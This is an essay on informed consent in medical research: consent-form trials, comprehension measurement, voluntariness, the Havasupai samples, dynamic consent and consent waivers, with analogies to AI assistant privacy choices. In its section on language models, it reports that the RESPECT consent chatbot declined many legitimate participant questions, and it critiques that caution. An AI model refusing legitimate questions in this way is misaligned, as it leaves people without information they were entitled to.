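Estimates of how common therapeutic misconception is vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things. Tam and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants (confidence interval 50.1% to 73.2%) did not have it, so roughly 38% did. But they defined it as not knowing that the treatment might fail, whereas Appelbaum's original observation concerned how patients thought doctors had chosen their treatment. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* treats these as two forms of the misconception: believing that researchers will tailor the procedures to the participant, and having an unreasonable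 view of the likely benefit.

Other writers would not call every overestimate a misconception. The bioethicists Horng and Grady use the term "therapeutic misestimation" for getting the odds of benefit or harm badly wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who greatly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. The violinist may still know that the trial is research. Horng and Grady think a therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem, but that the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and the person's circumstances.

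The rate of misconception a study finds can depend heavily on how it defines misconception. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 50 American cancer patients, all of whom knew they were in a research study and recognised its purpose. Only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. The rate of misconception among these patients would therefore be zero if researchers asked only whether they knew they were in research, but 80% if researchers asked about the uncertain benefits and added risks.

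Understanding also varies with the kind of trial. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose, so participants may have little to gain medically. Tam and colleagues found that people in these trials were more likely than others to have the misconception, but also more likely to understand the risks and their right to withdraw. People can apparently understand a consent form's warnings and still be wrong about whom the study is meant to help. A user of an AI assistant could make a similar mistake by assuming that the company keeps their chats for the user's benefit.

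Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues wrote in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) that nobody had yet found an effective way to reduce the misconception. Some people worried that correcting it would make recruitment harder. If they are right, some participants join because of the misconception.

### Trials of better consent

Researchers have tried simpler forms, videos, longer conversations and quizzes. In a 2004 review, Flory and Emanuel concluded that multimedia and improved forms had only limited success, and that having someone spend more time talking to each participant was most effective. In an interview published as *Study needed on consent process*, Emanuel said a few million dollars would be enough to find out which methods worked best.

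Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 interventions, all tested in randomised trials, and could pool the results of 22. They used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Zero means no difference.

| Method | Interventions with a significant gain | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
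|---|---|---|
| Video and computer presentations | 5 of 16 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
| Improved consent forms | 9 of 22 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 6 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Testing with feedback | 1 of 3 | Not pooled |

The effect of 1.73 for improved forms probably overstates how much they help in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large would put the average reader of an improved form above about 96% of the people who read the ordinary one. Most of the effect comes from simulations, in which people imagine deciding whether to join a study. The pooled effect was 2.23 in simulations but 0.57 in real studies, where the confidence interval just included zero.

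In the individual trials, too, scores rose more in simulations than in real studies. In simulations, a simplified form raised average scores from 72% to 88% among emergency patients, and a colour booklet raised them from 64% to 85% among healthy volunteers. The four simplified forms tested in real studies raised scores by one to three percentage points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Two large-print versions didn't help overall either.

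Only one of the seven changes to forms in real studies produced a significant gain in understanding, and it changed more than the wording. Researchers asked some new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in. These mothers scored 47% on average, compared with 30% for those asked to opt in. With only 44 participants, the trial was too small to show that opt-out makes people better informed.

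Longer conversations have a better record in real studies, although there are few trials. In the largest, 230 cancer patients had the usual explanation, and some also had a phone call with an oncology nurse. Those who had the call scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for the rest. In another trial, requiring doctors to cover everything in a uniform way raised scores from 62% to 74%. But an extra conversation with the enrolling physician made almost no difference for patients with HIV, and a group discussion in India made none. Nishimura and colleagues give two different pooled effects for discussion, 0.53 in their summary and 1.03 in their results, so the size of the benefit is unclear, but both figures favour discussion.

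Testing with feedback produced one of the largest gains in a real study. Elderly volunteers who could retake a quiz after getting something wrong averaged 89% by the end, compared with 69% for those who could not. The higher scores may partly reflect practice at the quiz. Still, a quiz can show a researcher what a particular person has misunderstood, which a signature or a click on "I agree" cannot do.

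Better explanations do not seem to annoy participants. In Nishimura and colleagues' review, satisfaction stayed the same or improved, and recruitment fell in only one of the trials that tracked it. However, according to *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, an older review (Edwards, 1998) found that people with more information and more time to think tended to consent less often. That would be a point in favour of disclosure, since it suggests that some people say no because of what they learn.

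Electronic consent has produced modest results. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* compares it with paper consent across 20 studies with 6,769 participants. None of the studies found that electronic consent reduced overall understanding, but many found no significant difference, and some reported an improvement without testing whether it could be due to chance.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of form length. The researchers randomly gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial. A drug company had used the long form in a real study. Participants imagined that they were patients deciding whether to join, then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

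| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form used simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and timelines of visits. Its readers gave about two more correct answers than readers of the long form. The short form was as easy to read as the medium one, but its readers scored significantly lower than the medium form's readers and about the same as the long form's. Brevity alone is therefore a poor goal, although someone with only six minutes would presumably learn more from a three-page form than from the first few pages of a 21-page one.

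Emanuel and colleagues also cite evidence that people routinely ignore a full consent form when it comes with a short summary. This is a problem for the layered notice that O'Neill's argument seemed to favour, because most users may learn only what is in the summary.

These results are probably better than a privacy notice would achieve in ordinary use. The participants knew they would be tested and had to spend a minimum time on each page. A user who has just opened an AI assistant to ask about medication has neither of these reasons to read carefully.

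### Language models that explain consent forms

Conversation takes staff time, which is one reason for the interest in using software instead. An early experiment in 2009 used a computerised character to explain a consent form to healthy volunteers. Those who used it scored 42% on average, compared with 39% for people who heard the explanation from a human. Only 18 people took part in the comparison, far too few to show that the two methods were equally good.

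Researchers have since used GPT-4 to summarise the consent forms for cancer trials and write multiple-choice questions about them, as Waters (2025) describes in *AI meets informed consent*. The summaries were easier to read than the forms. More than 80% of the people surveyed said they understood the trial better afterwards, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, but the model made errors when it went beyond the original text.

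That 80% is hard to interpret. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, people felt almost equally well informed whichever form they had read, even though their average scores differed by up to 14 percentage points. A clear summary could easily make people more confident without making them much better informed.

Other studies assess the text a model produces. Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, had a model write consent forms and assessed how readable, understandable and actionable they were. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* reports that ChatGPT made existing forms easier to read while keeping the medical and legal content adequate, though medical professionals were generally more critical of the revised forms than lay readers. These checks are useful, but the trials of simplified forms in real studies showed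 that easier text doesn't always improve understanding.

A chatbot can also answer a participant's questions, which makes it more like the nurse on the telephone. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, built a research assistant that looks up approved study documents before it replies. They worried about both wrong answers and correct answers that a chatbot shouldn't give, such as advice on whether to join or reassurance that might sway someone. So they tested it on 36 legitimate questions and 100 it should refuse.

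RESPECT refused 97% of the inappropriate questions but answered only 69% of the legitimate ones. GPT-4, given the consent document but no special safeguards, refused 90% of the inappropriate questions, answered all of the legitimate ones, and scored higher for accuracy. For a low-risk study like the one Giorgi and colleagues used, RESPECT's extra caution may not be worth leaving legitimate questions unanswered, since a participant who can't get an answer may give up or guess.

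Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers, mostly above 4 out of 5, but no prospective participants took a comprehension test. Giorgi and colleagues say RESPECT's effect on prospective participants is still unknown. They cite a study in which language models did well on medical tasks by themselves but did not improve the decisions of members of the public who used them.

An AI assistant could explain its privacy notice in the same way, when a user is about to mention their drinking. The evidence on conversation makes this worth trying. But RESPECT's problem would be more serious here, because the user might ask whether it is safe to go on, and the company that built the assistant has an interest in the answer.

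### Do these studies measure understanding or memory?

Nearly all these figures come from tests, and critics can reasonably object that a test taken after the decision measures what people remember. One Canadian study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review questioned people between two months and five years after they had consented. Tam and colleagues found that later testing was associated with lower scores on confidentiality and on naming a risk, but participants might have understood both when they consented.

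Forgetting can't explain all the misunderstanding. In a South African vaccine trial, researchers questioned parents within an hour of the consent discussion, and only 65.1% understood that taking part was voluntary and 73.3% understood confidentiality. Emanuel and colleagues tested people straight after they had read the form, and readers of the long version still got about a third of the answers wrong. An Italian study let people with multiple sclerosis consult the form, so they didn't have to rely on memory. All of them understood that they could withdraw, but correct answers to questions about confidentiality ranged from 29% to 93%.

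Tests can also make people look better informed than they are. Someone who knows nothing will get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right by guessing. If 75% of participants answer such a question correctly, and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, then only 50% know it. Tam and colleagues found lower scores on several items, including the purpose of the study and the freedom to withdraw, when researchers asked people to answer in their own words. However, open questions can penalise people who understand something but struggle to express it.

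Participants may also remember a fact without seeing what follows from it. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* reports that participants answered about 90% of factual questions correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. On the one question that required an inference, about 35% of each group answered correctly. A single question is weak evidence, and it may have been a bad one. But a similar gap would matter for privacy notices, because a user may know that the company keeps chats and still not work out what someone could learn from a year of them.

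The instruments used to measure participants' understanding are often weak. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found that researchers used "understanding" to cover factual recall, reasoning, appreciation of one's own situation and even voluntariness. Only twelve of the studies tested people before they gave consent, when there was still time to correct a mistake. Only three instruments had strong evidence of reliability and validity, and the most popular questionnaire, which takes about seven minutes, was not among them.

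One of the three nearly answers the objection about memory. A researcher listens to a recording of the recruitment conversation and scores what the recruiter explained and what the participant seemed to understand. This measures understanding at about the time of the decision, without a quiz. But the method takes 56 minutes per conversation, and a participant who understands everything but says little may be hard to score.

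The exact percentages are therefore only partly reliable, and small differences between studies are hardly reliable at all. The broader finding that many people consent without understanding important facts is much more reliable, because it also appears when people are tested immediately and when they have the form in front of them.

Sometimes memory is the right thing to measure. A participant who understood in March that they could leave a trial, but has forgotten by June, can't use that right. Similarly, what a user understood from a privacy notice they saw once at sign-up helps them months later only if they still remember it. A test given months later is a fair way to judge whether the notice still protects them, though it is a poor way to judge whether a patient understood an operation before agreeing to it.

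## When does an informed participant still lack a real choice?

People can understand a study well and know that they may refuse, yet still not be free to refuse. The bioethicist Christine Grady, quoted in the Duke Chronicle (2012), suggested that researchers ask participants "are you free to refuse or withdraw and if not, why not?" instead of asking whether they know about the right to refuse.

Only 27% of participants in the Ethiopian malnutrition survey knew that they could withdraw. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that 56.2% described their participation as voluntary, while 28.7% said they had felt pressured and 15.1% unduly influenced. So at least 29% of participants called their participation voluntary without knowing that they could leave.

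People can feel pressured and still have a choice. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, people who clearly knew that joining a proposed genetic study was voluntary often felt some pressure anyway. Half felt a social duty to join, and 99% had high trust in the researchers. Trust and duty push people towards saying yes but take nothing away from those who say no, so what someone would lose by refusing is a better guide to whether they had a real choice.

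### Threats, inducements and bad alternatives

Most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or than they should be, unless they agree. Medicine tends to use a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a threat of slight pain would usually invalidate a patient's consent.

Patients may feel an unspoken threat when their own doctor invites them into a study, because they may worry about getting worse care if they refuse. The usual view is that their consent is invalid if the worry is justified or the doctor caused it on purpose. Many people think it is also invalid when the doctor did nothing to cause the worry, because the patient depends on the doctor and can't be sure that refusing is safe. *Tailoring Consent to Context* describes a similar problem among poor patients with podoconiosis, a disease that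 makes the legs swell. It was unclear whether they knew they could refuse to take part in research without losing routine treatment from the organisation that helped to run the research.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgement, such as a large sum of cash for joining a risky study. Philosophers who have examined the idea tend to worry less about it than other bioethicists do, because they think people seldom lose the ability to reason about an offer. The review *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* found little sign of coercion, but reported that some investigators overstated how well treatments worked and that clinicians stressed the reduced or waived fees. Overstating the benefits is deceit whether or not money is involved. The lower fees are harder to judge, since free treatment may be the only treatment a poor patient can get.

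Philosophers call this a "no choice" situation. Their standard example is a poor patient who needs an expensive drug to survive and can get it only by joining a risky or very unpleasant trial. Although nobody has threatened the patient, some people think the consent is involuntary, and the trial unethical, because the patient has no decent option. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* similarly warns that a decision to join a study may not be voluntary if the study is the only way to get clinical care.

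The usual reply is to imagine a rich patient with the same disease, who can buy the drug but will suffer badly from its side effects. This patient has no decent alternative either, because without the drug they will die. If that made their consent involuntary, a doctor would be wrong to give them the drug, which is absurd. So a lack of decent alternatives can't be enough to invalidate the poor patient's consent.

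One answer is that injustice causes the poor patient's problem, whereas the rich patient is simply ill. The Stanford entry tests this answer against the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, after which US military doctors performed life-saving amputations with the patients' consent. Operating would have been right even if builders had ignored safety rules, or if past US interference in Haitian politics was partly to blame for the injuries. So background injustice doesn't seem to invalidate the consent.

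Miller and Wertheimer think an offer is coercive if the offer itself unfairly reduces someone's options. A robber who demands "your money or your life" does this, because a minute earlier the victim could keep both. A clinical trial gives a poor patient an option they didn't have before. Other philosophers agree that this isn't coercion but think having no decent alternative still makes a choice somewhat less voluntary.

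A small change to the example supports their argument. Suppose the investigators give the drug free to everyone they invite, including those who decline to join. The poor patient now seems freer to decide, and the invitation is easier to defend, because refusing no longer means losing the free drug. Nobody could make refusing easier for the rich patient in this way, because the side effects come with the drug.

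A poor patient's consent can still be valid when joining a trial is the only way to get the drug. If sponsors had to give the drug to everyone they invited, even people who declined to take part, some would cancel the trial and the patient would get nothing. But a person who would lose so much by refusing would agree to almost any terms. Their signature is therefore weak evidence that the terms are fair, and someone else needs to check them.

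The user in version A who needs advice about medication faces a milder version of the same problem. By the usual definition, the company has not coerced them unless it already owed them an answer on better terms. But the company, like the investigators, could remove much of what the user loses by refusing, in its case by answering even if the user doesn't agree to training. The company may say, perhaps correctly, that training pays for a free service, and it could publish figures to support this.

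### A patient who declines to be recorded

Even a written right to refuse can fail in practice. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses a hypothetical example in which a patient, XY, is about to see a new physician, Dr M, at a clinic that uses AI software to record and transcribe visits and draft notes for the medical record. XY wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms, but doesn't want that conversation recorded. XY therefore declines on the consent form, where the clinic promises that refusing won't interfere with the care given in a "normal visit".

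At the visit, a medical assistant tells XY that most patients consent, and isn't sure how the visit would go ahead if XY refuses. XY mentions the promise on the form. Dr M explains that they now rely on the software for their notes and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY hesitates, feels awkward and agrees. Dr M orders routine screening and asks whether XY has any other questions. XY says no.

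XY knew about the recording, had a good reason to refuse and had refused in writing. But the clinic had reorganised its work around the software without arranging another way for Dr M to take notes. Dr M's question made refusing even harder, because to answer honestly XY would have had to mention the drugs before the two of them had settled whether the software would be on.

Gerke and Simon mainly criticise how the staff presented the choice. By saying that most patients consent and then asking for a reason, the staff treated agreement as normal and left XY to challenge a doctor's authority. XY might also have feared seeming difficult to Dr M. A patient with limited insurance or no reliable transport may be unable to find another doctor who doesn't use the software.

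US law gives patients like XY only partial protection. The doctrine of informed consent usually covers treatments and procedures, so Gerke and Simon think Dr M probably has no duty under it even to mention the software. Wiretapping laws may require consent to the recording. In *US v Hollern*, a court convicted a chiropractor whose patients had agreed to be recorded for medical purposes, but who used the recordings to teach others how to persuade patients to buy long courses of treatment. But XY eventually agreed to the use the clinic described, so these laws might not help.

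The article recommends alternative workflows, but its examples are mostly ways to provide more information: a short video, staff who can answer questions, and a website where patients can read their notes. These might reassure some patients, but XY had already considered the information and decided. A doctor who could take notes by hand would have helped XY.

Recording may benefit many patients, since a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to them. But in this case the clinic got its recording, and XY never got an answer about the drugs. Similarly, a user who leaves their drinking out of a question to an AI assistant keeps it private but gives up an answer that takes it into account.

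### Withdrawing after researchers have used the data

XY had to decide within a few minutes. Research participants also have a right to change their minds later, and the Stanford entry suggests they may be unable to give up this right, much as people can't agree to become slaves.

Leaving a study prevents further injections or blood tests, but it may do little to remove data already collected. Suppose a participant gives blood in January. If they withdraw in February, the laboratory can destroy the sample. By June, the laboratory may have analysed the sample and sent the results to other universities, so destroying the blood no longer removes the data. By December, the researchers may have published averages that include this participant, and they can't remove one person's contribution from articles people have already read.

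Removing names from samples can make it harder for participants to withdraw, because researchers may no longer be able to tell which sample belongs to whom. According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, US rules on human subjects don't cover research on samples and data that nobody can link to a person. But enough genetic information may identify someone even without a name.

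Researchers sometimes have a good reason to keep data after a participant leaves. If people mostly drop out of a drug trial because the drug makes them ill, deleting their results would make the drug look safer than it is. Participants can accept or reject this practice only if they hear about it before joining.

Many consent forms leave it out. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined forms from 114 trials involving AI that were publicly available on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US trial registry, in June 2025. Every form guaranteed the right to withdraw, but their policies on data already collected varied:

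| Data after withdrawal | Forms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 51 | 44.7% |
| Researchers destroy the data | 30 | 26.3% |
| Researchers keep using the data | 29 | 25.4% |
| The participant chooses | 4 | 3.5% |

Participants in the first group of trials knew they could leave, but not what leaving would achieve. Information about future research was also incomplete: 52 forms didn't mention it, 31 allowed it without further consent, 23 required new consent and 8 ruled it out.

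Most of the forms were hard to read as well. Su and colleagues used the SMOG index, which uses the number of long words in a text to estimate the level of education needed to read it. A score of 13, roughly the first year of college, means about 90 words of three or more syllables in 30 sentences. Only 14% of the forms scored below 13 and were short enough to read in about ten minutes. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. Of all the forms, 58% didn't explain what type of AI the trial used or what it was for.

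The consent forms in the registry may differ from the ones participants signed, and researchers may have explained more in person. Su and colleagues also didn't test how much participants understood. Still, someone who wants to withdraw two years later is more likely to have the form than to remember the conversation.

### The Havasupai samples

The right to withdraw is also useless to people who don't know what researchers are doing with their data. In 1989, members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, asked Arizona State University anthropologist John Martin to help them understand why diabetes was increasing among them. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, and researchers collected blood from tribe members between 1990 and 1994.

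Sources differ on the number of donors. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native) reports about 400, while *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* describes about 100 in 1990 and about 130 more over the next few years.

Both quote the same broad consent wording, which allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". But the tribal council had authorised research on diabetes, and donors believed their blood would be used for that. The researchers didn't find the genetic link they sought and abandoned the diabetes study in 1991 without telling the tribe. They also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Carletta Tilousi, a tribe member, discovered this in 2003 at a dissertation presentation.

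The tribe and some of its members sued. A lower court ruled against them because it thought they had not followed Arizona's rules for giving notice of a claim, but the Arizona Court of Appeals (2008) reversed that decision. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, to return the blood samples. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that the settlement left open a difficult question for genetic research, since no court had decided whether the donors' consent covered the later studies.

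The university could reasonably argue that the consent wording covered research on schizophrenia, which is a behavioural or medical disorder. Its case for research into the tribe's origins was much weaker. But the donors couldn't refuse either study because they didn't know about them. If the researchers had written to them in 1991, people could have asked for their blood back more than a decade earlier. This is a strong argument for disclosure, provided that it comes before the new use and the donors can act on it.

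Even then, individual refusals would have given limited protection. A study of the tribe's origins or inbreeding affects members who never gave blood, and one donor can't prevent it by withdrawing. The damage can also extend to medical care. One woman who gave blood told the journalist Bommersbach, "I trusted them, and that was broken." She no longer goes to the village clinic where the researchers took her blood.

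### Broad and dynamic consent

Researchers can't describe studies that nobody has thought of yet. With broad consent, they ask once for permission that covers future studies, and US regulations have let participants give it for stored blood since 2018. It suits people who are glad to help and don't want to hear about each study. But the Havasupai case shows how much later uses can differ from what donors expected. *Arizona State University Case*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institutes of Health, suggests extra limits for groups that may find certain topics sensitive.

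Dynamic consent lets participants make more specific choices, usually online, and change them as new uses arise. Critics worry about "consent fatigue". *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* warns that people who get too many requests may start to agree automatically, as they do with privacy terms on websites. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* distinguishes "push" systems, which send participants requests, from "pull" systems. A push system may send so many requests that people disengage, while a pull system relies on people to check for themselves.

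Three studies show what happened when researchers offered dynamic consent to real participants:

- Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, describe a long-term health study in northern Italy. Participants made their choices when they enrolled and could change some of them later.
- Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, tested an optional website for people in an Australian study of genetic heart conditions.
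- Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied couples in Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian genetic screening project. Participants could answer ten questions about future research or give only broad consent.

| | People in the study | Made specific choices or registered | Later changed a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
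| CHRIS | 13,393 | All, as part of enrolment | 22 |
| CTRL | 600 | 91 (15%) | 0 |
| Mackenzie's Mission | 18,212 | 4,288 (23.5%) | 282 |

Few people changed their minds. In Mackenzie's Mission, 282 people changed their answers, but many of them were probably correcting their first answers, since about 60% of changes by people using the project's website came within an hour of the first selection. In the CTRL paper, Haas and colleagues ask how much researchers should invest in platforms that participants hardly use.

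Many people who gave broad consent in Mackenzie's Mission may never have seen the alternative, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that they didn't want a choice. On the main website, the questions that offered it were on a separate page marked as optional, and about 23% of people answered them. Among those who didn't, 91% never opened the page. For 86 people who enrolled through another system, usually because of a technical problem, the questions were part of the normal sequence of pages, and 87% answered. All 132 people who went through the questions with a member of staff made selections. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, but the difference is so large that the page's position probably explains most of it.

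The choices also mattered to the people who made them. Of those who answered, 78% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 34% would let commercial organisations do so. People who take the trouble to answer may be more cautious than the rest, but it would still be risky to assume that everyone who gave broad consent was happy with commercial use.

Evidence on fatigue is less clear. More than 90% of people who registered for CTRL answered all the questions. The researchers later emailed 50 people who had asked to know when their data was shared, and none logged back in to change their choices or stop the messages. Haas and colleagues conclude that they didn't observe consent fatigue. But the result would be the same if people had stopped reading the emails, and the 85% who never registered may have included those most likely to tire of such requests.

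Mascalzoni and colleagues think the worry about fatigue comes from a misunderstanding, because participants in CHRIS don't have to approve every study and can choose how to be contacted. In a 2014 survey, participants valued being able to change their choices. But people who didn't agree to CHRIS's main terms, including data storage, couldn't take part.

People seem most likely to reconsider when something prompts them. In Mackenzie's Mission, 42 people changed their choices within a week of receiving their genetic test results, and 43 did so after an email warning that their choices would soon become final. Only one person changed their choices after news of a large data breach at an insurer.

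*Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* proposes combining the two approaches. Participants would opt in to future research in general, then get an email about each new use with a link to opt out. The proposal was untested, as far as its authors knew. It would help only people who read the emails, but it would let them refuse a new study, a chance the Havasupai donors never had.

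### A test for effective choice

Four questions help to show whether someone has an effective choice about a practice:

1. Can the person refuse this practice? Being free to avoid the whole service may be too blunt a choice.
2. What would refusing cost them, and could the organisation reduce that cost?
3. Would refusing change what happens?
4. Can they refuse later, and how much would that undo?

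The last question matters most for data that an organisation may keep and reuse for years.

| | Can they refuse? | Cost of refusing | Would it change the practice? | Can they refuse later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor patient, joining the trial | Yes | Losing a drug they need to live | Yes | Yes, but they may lose the drug |
| XY, AI recording | Yes, on paper | An awkward visit, perhaps worse care | Unclear, as the clinic had no other plan | For future visits |
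| Havasupai donors, later studies | No, they didn't know | None, if anyone had asked | They never had the chance | Only after 2003, when much of the research was done |
| Version A user, storage | Only by not sending the message | Possibly dangerous advice | Not for messages they send | No |
| Version B user, training | Yes, by opting out | Almost none | Yes | Yes, but earlier training remains |
| Version C user, training | Yes, by doing nothing | Almost none | Yes | Yes, but earlier training remains |

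The answers for version B assume that the user can find the setting. If it is on a page that hardly anyone opens, most users can't refuse in practice, even though the option exists.

A company can answer the first, third and fourth questions in writing, and outsiders can check at least some of the answers by trying to refuse. The loss from refusing is harder to assess because it depends on why someone uses the service.

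## When does medical research accept notice instead of consent?

Medical researchers can sometimes search thousands of old hospital records, or test a treatment on someone who arrives unconscious, without asking for consent. The people involved may get only a public notice, or no notice at all. These studies are the closest match in medicine to version A, but they come with conditions that version A lacks.

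### Waivers for low-risk studies

Under the Common Rule, a review board can grant a waiver of consent, which lets a study go ahead without participants' permission. Section 46.116(f), in the current text on eCFR, requires the board to find and document that the study meets five criteria:

1. It involves no more than minimal risk to participants.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
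3. If it uses identifiable information or samples, researchers could not practicably carry it out with non-identifiable ones.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, researchers will give participants further relevant information afterwards.

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, adopted matching criteria in December 2023 for the trials it oversees.

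Minimal risk means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than what people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. In a 2008 letter, an HHS advisory committee said "daily life" refers to that of an average person, so researchers studying people with dangerous jobs, for instance, couldn't treat the dangers of those jobs as normal.

The committee read the second criterion strictly. The research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, and cost, speed or convenience alone isn't enough to show that. A study of 20-year-old records might qualify because many of the patients have died or moved, and studying only the rest could give a misleading result. Asking for consent can also create a risk if researchers have to attach names to anonymous data to contact people. In 2013 the HHS committee proposed replacing "practicably" with "reasonably", but the current regulation keeps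 the stricter word.

For the fourth criterion, the committee told boards to consider whether participants would object if they knew about the waiver. One of its examples is research on placentas, which have special meaning in some cultures. A board can waive consent for people who were never asked, but it can't waive consent for using someone's identifiable data if that person has already refused broad consent.

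Researchers with a waiver don't have to give advance notice, and the committee thought the fifth criterion usually wouldn't apply to studies of existing records. A patient whose records are used in such a study may know less about it than the user in version A knows about training. The board protects the patient by checking that the risk is low and that there is a good reason not to ask for consent.

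### Trials on people who can't answer

In the PAMPer trial, which ran from 2014 to 2017, crews on US air ambulances gave some badly injured patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, and gave others standard care. Patients with severe bleeding can rarely discuss a trial, so PAMPer relied on a special rule for emergency research.

*Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR, 21 CFR 50.24) applies only when patients' lives are in danger and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Treatment must be needed before researchers can get consent from the patient or a legal representative, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. The trial must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, and its risks must be reasonable given their condition. So the exception, unlike a waiver for a low-risk study, can cover fairly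 dangerous experiments.

Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the local community and publicise their plans, including the risks and expected benefits. They must try to reach each patient's representative while the treatment could still work. If they can't, they must try to find a family member and give them the chance to object. As soon as feasible, they must tell the patient or family about the enrolment and that the patient can leave the trial. An independent committee monitors the data, and researchers must publish the results after the trial.

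This publicity reaches very few of the patients enrolled in the trials. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues interviewed 93 PAMPer patients and relatives who had signed for them. None recalled hearing about the trial beforehand, and none knew they could have requested a bracelet to opt out. The median interview took place three and a half years after enrolment, and nearly half of them had forgotten the enrolment itself, so some may have forgotten a notice too.

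Forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. *Variation of community consultation and public disclosure* describes a trial of treatment for prolonged seizures in children at 15 sites. Staff gave information to at least 4,335 patients, and 158 of them joined an opt-out list. But only 12 of the 304 participants whom researchers later enrolled without consent had heard about the trial through these efforts, so the notice mostly reached people other than those who needed it.

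Wider publicity may not solve this. *Survey offers insight into informed consent* reports that about 8% of emergency department patients surveyed had heard of a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, and only about half of those knew any details. Roughly half of the patients surveyed had answered after widespread media coverage. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues, 2024) describes a social media campaign for a trauma trial at 52 sites. Advertisements reached 11.8 million people, and the trial's websites had 144,197 views, or about one for every 82 people reached.

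Most PAMPer patients and relatives approved of the trial anyway. About 90% were glad the patient had been enrolled, and 88% agreed with skipping consent in their own case, though this fell to 80% when Campwala and colleagues asked them to imagine that the treatment hadn't worked. These figures may be high, because the interviews covered only 70 of 169 enrolments and angry or bereaved families may have been less willing to talk. Even in this group, 8.6% said they would have opted out if they had known how, so the notice failed for them.

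Community consultation lets outsiders criticise a trial before it starts, even when few future patients hear of it. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* reports that people at nine town halls supported a trial of sedatives for patients who need a breathing tube, but stressed that researchers should tell patients promptly that they have been enrolled. However, people who attend such meetings may be unusually sympathetic. The PolyHeme survey found considerably less acceptance among emergency patients than earlier studies had found at community meetings.

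### Health records with an opt-out

England gives patients more say over research on their health records. Under the National Data Opt-out, they can refuse to let the health service share data from their records for research and planning. NHS England's *National data opt-out* explains that patients can set or change their choice online or in the NHS App. The choice stays in force after death, and health and adult social care organisations must apply it to every use the policy covers. The opt-out doesn't cover the use of data for a patient's own care, as the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data, pointed out in June 2026. Researchers who want to use confidential records without patients' consent generally also need approval from the Health Research Authority, a national regulator.

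This resembles version B, with outside approval added. But in a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults, Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) found that 36% didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure.

The survey also found that 27% of respondents thought they had opted out, compared with an official rate of 5.62%. If the sample matched the population, about four in five of these respondents were wrong. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered the whole UK and some people may have had a different opt-out in mind. NHS England's *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice* describes the present arrangements as complex and potentially confusing. Someone who wrongly believes they have refused has no reason to look for the setting, so they may be worse off than someone who knows they haven't.

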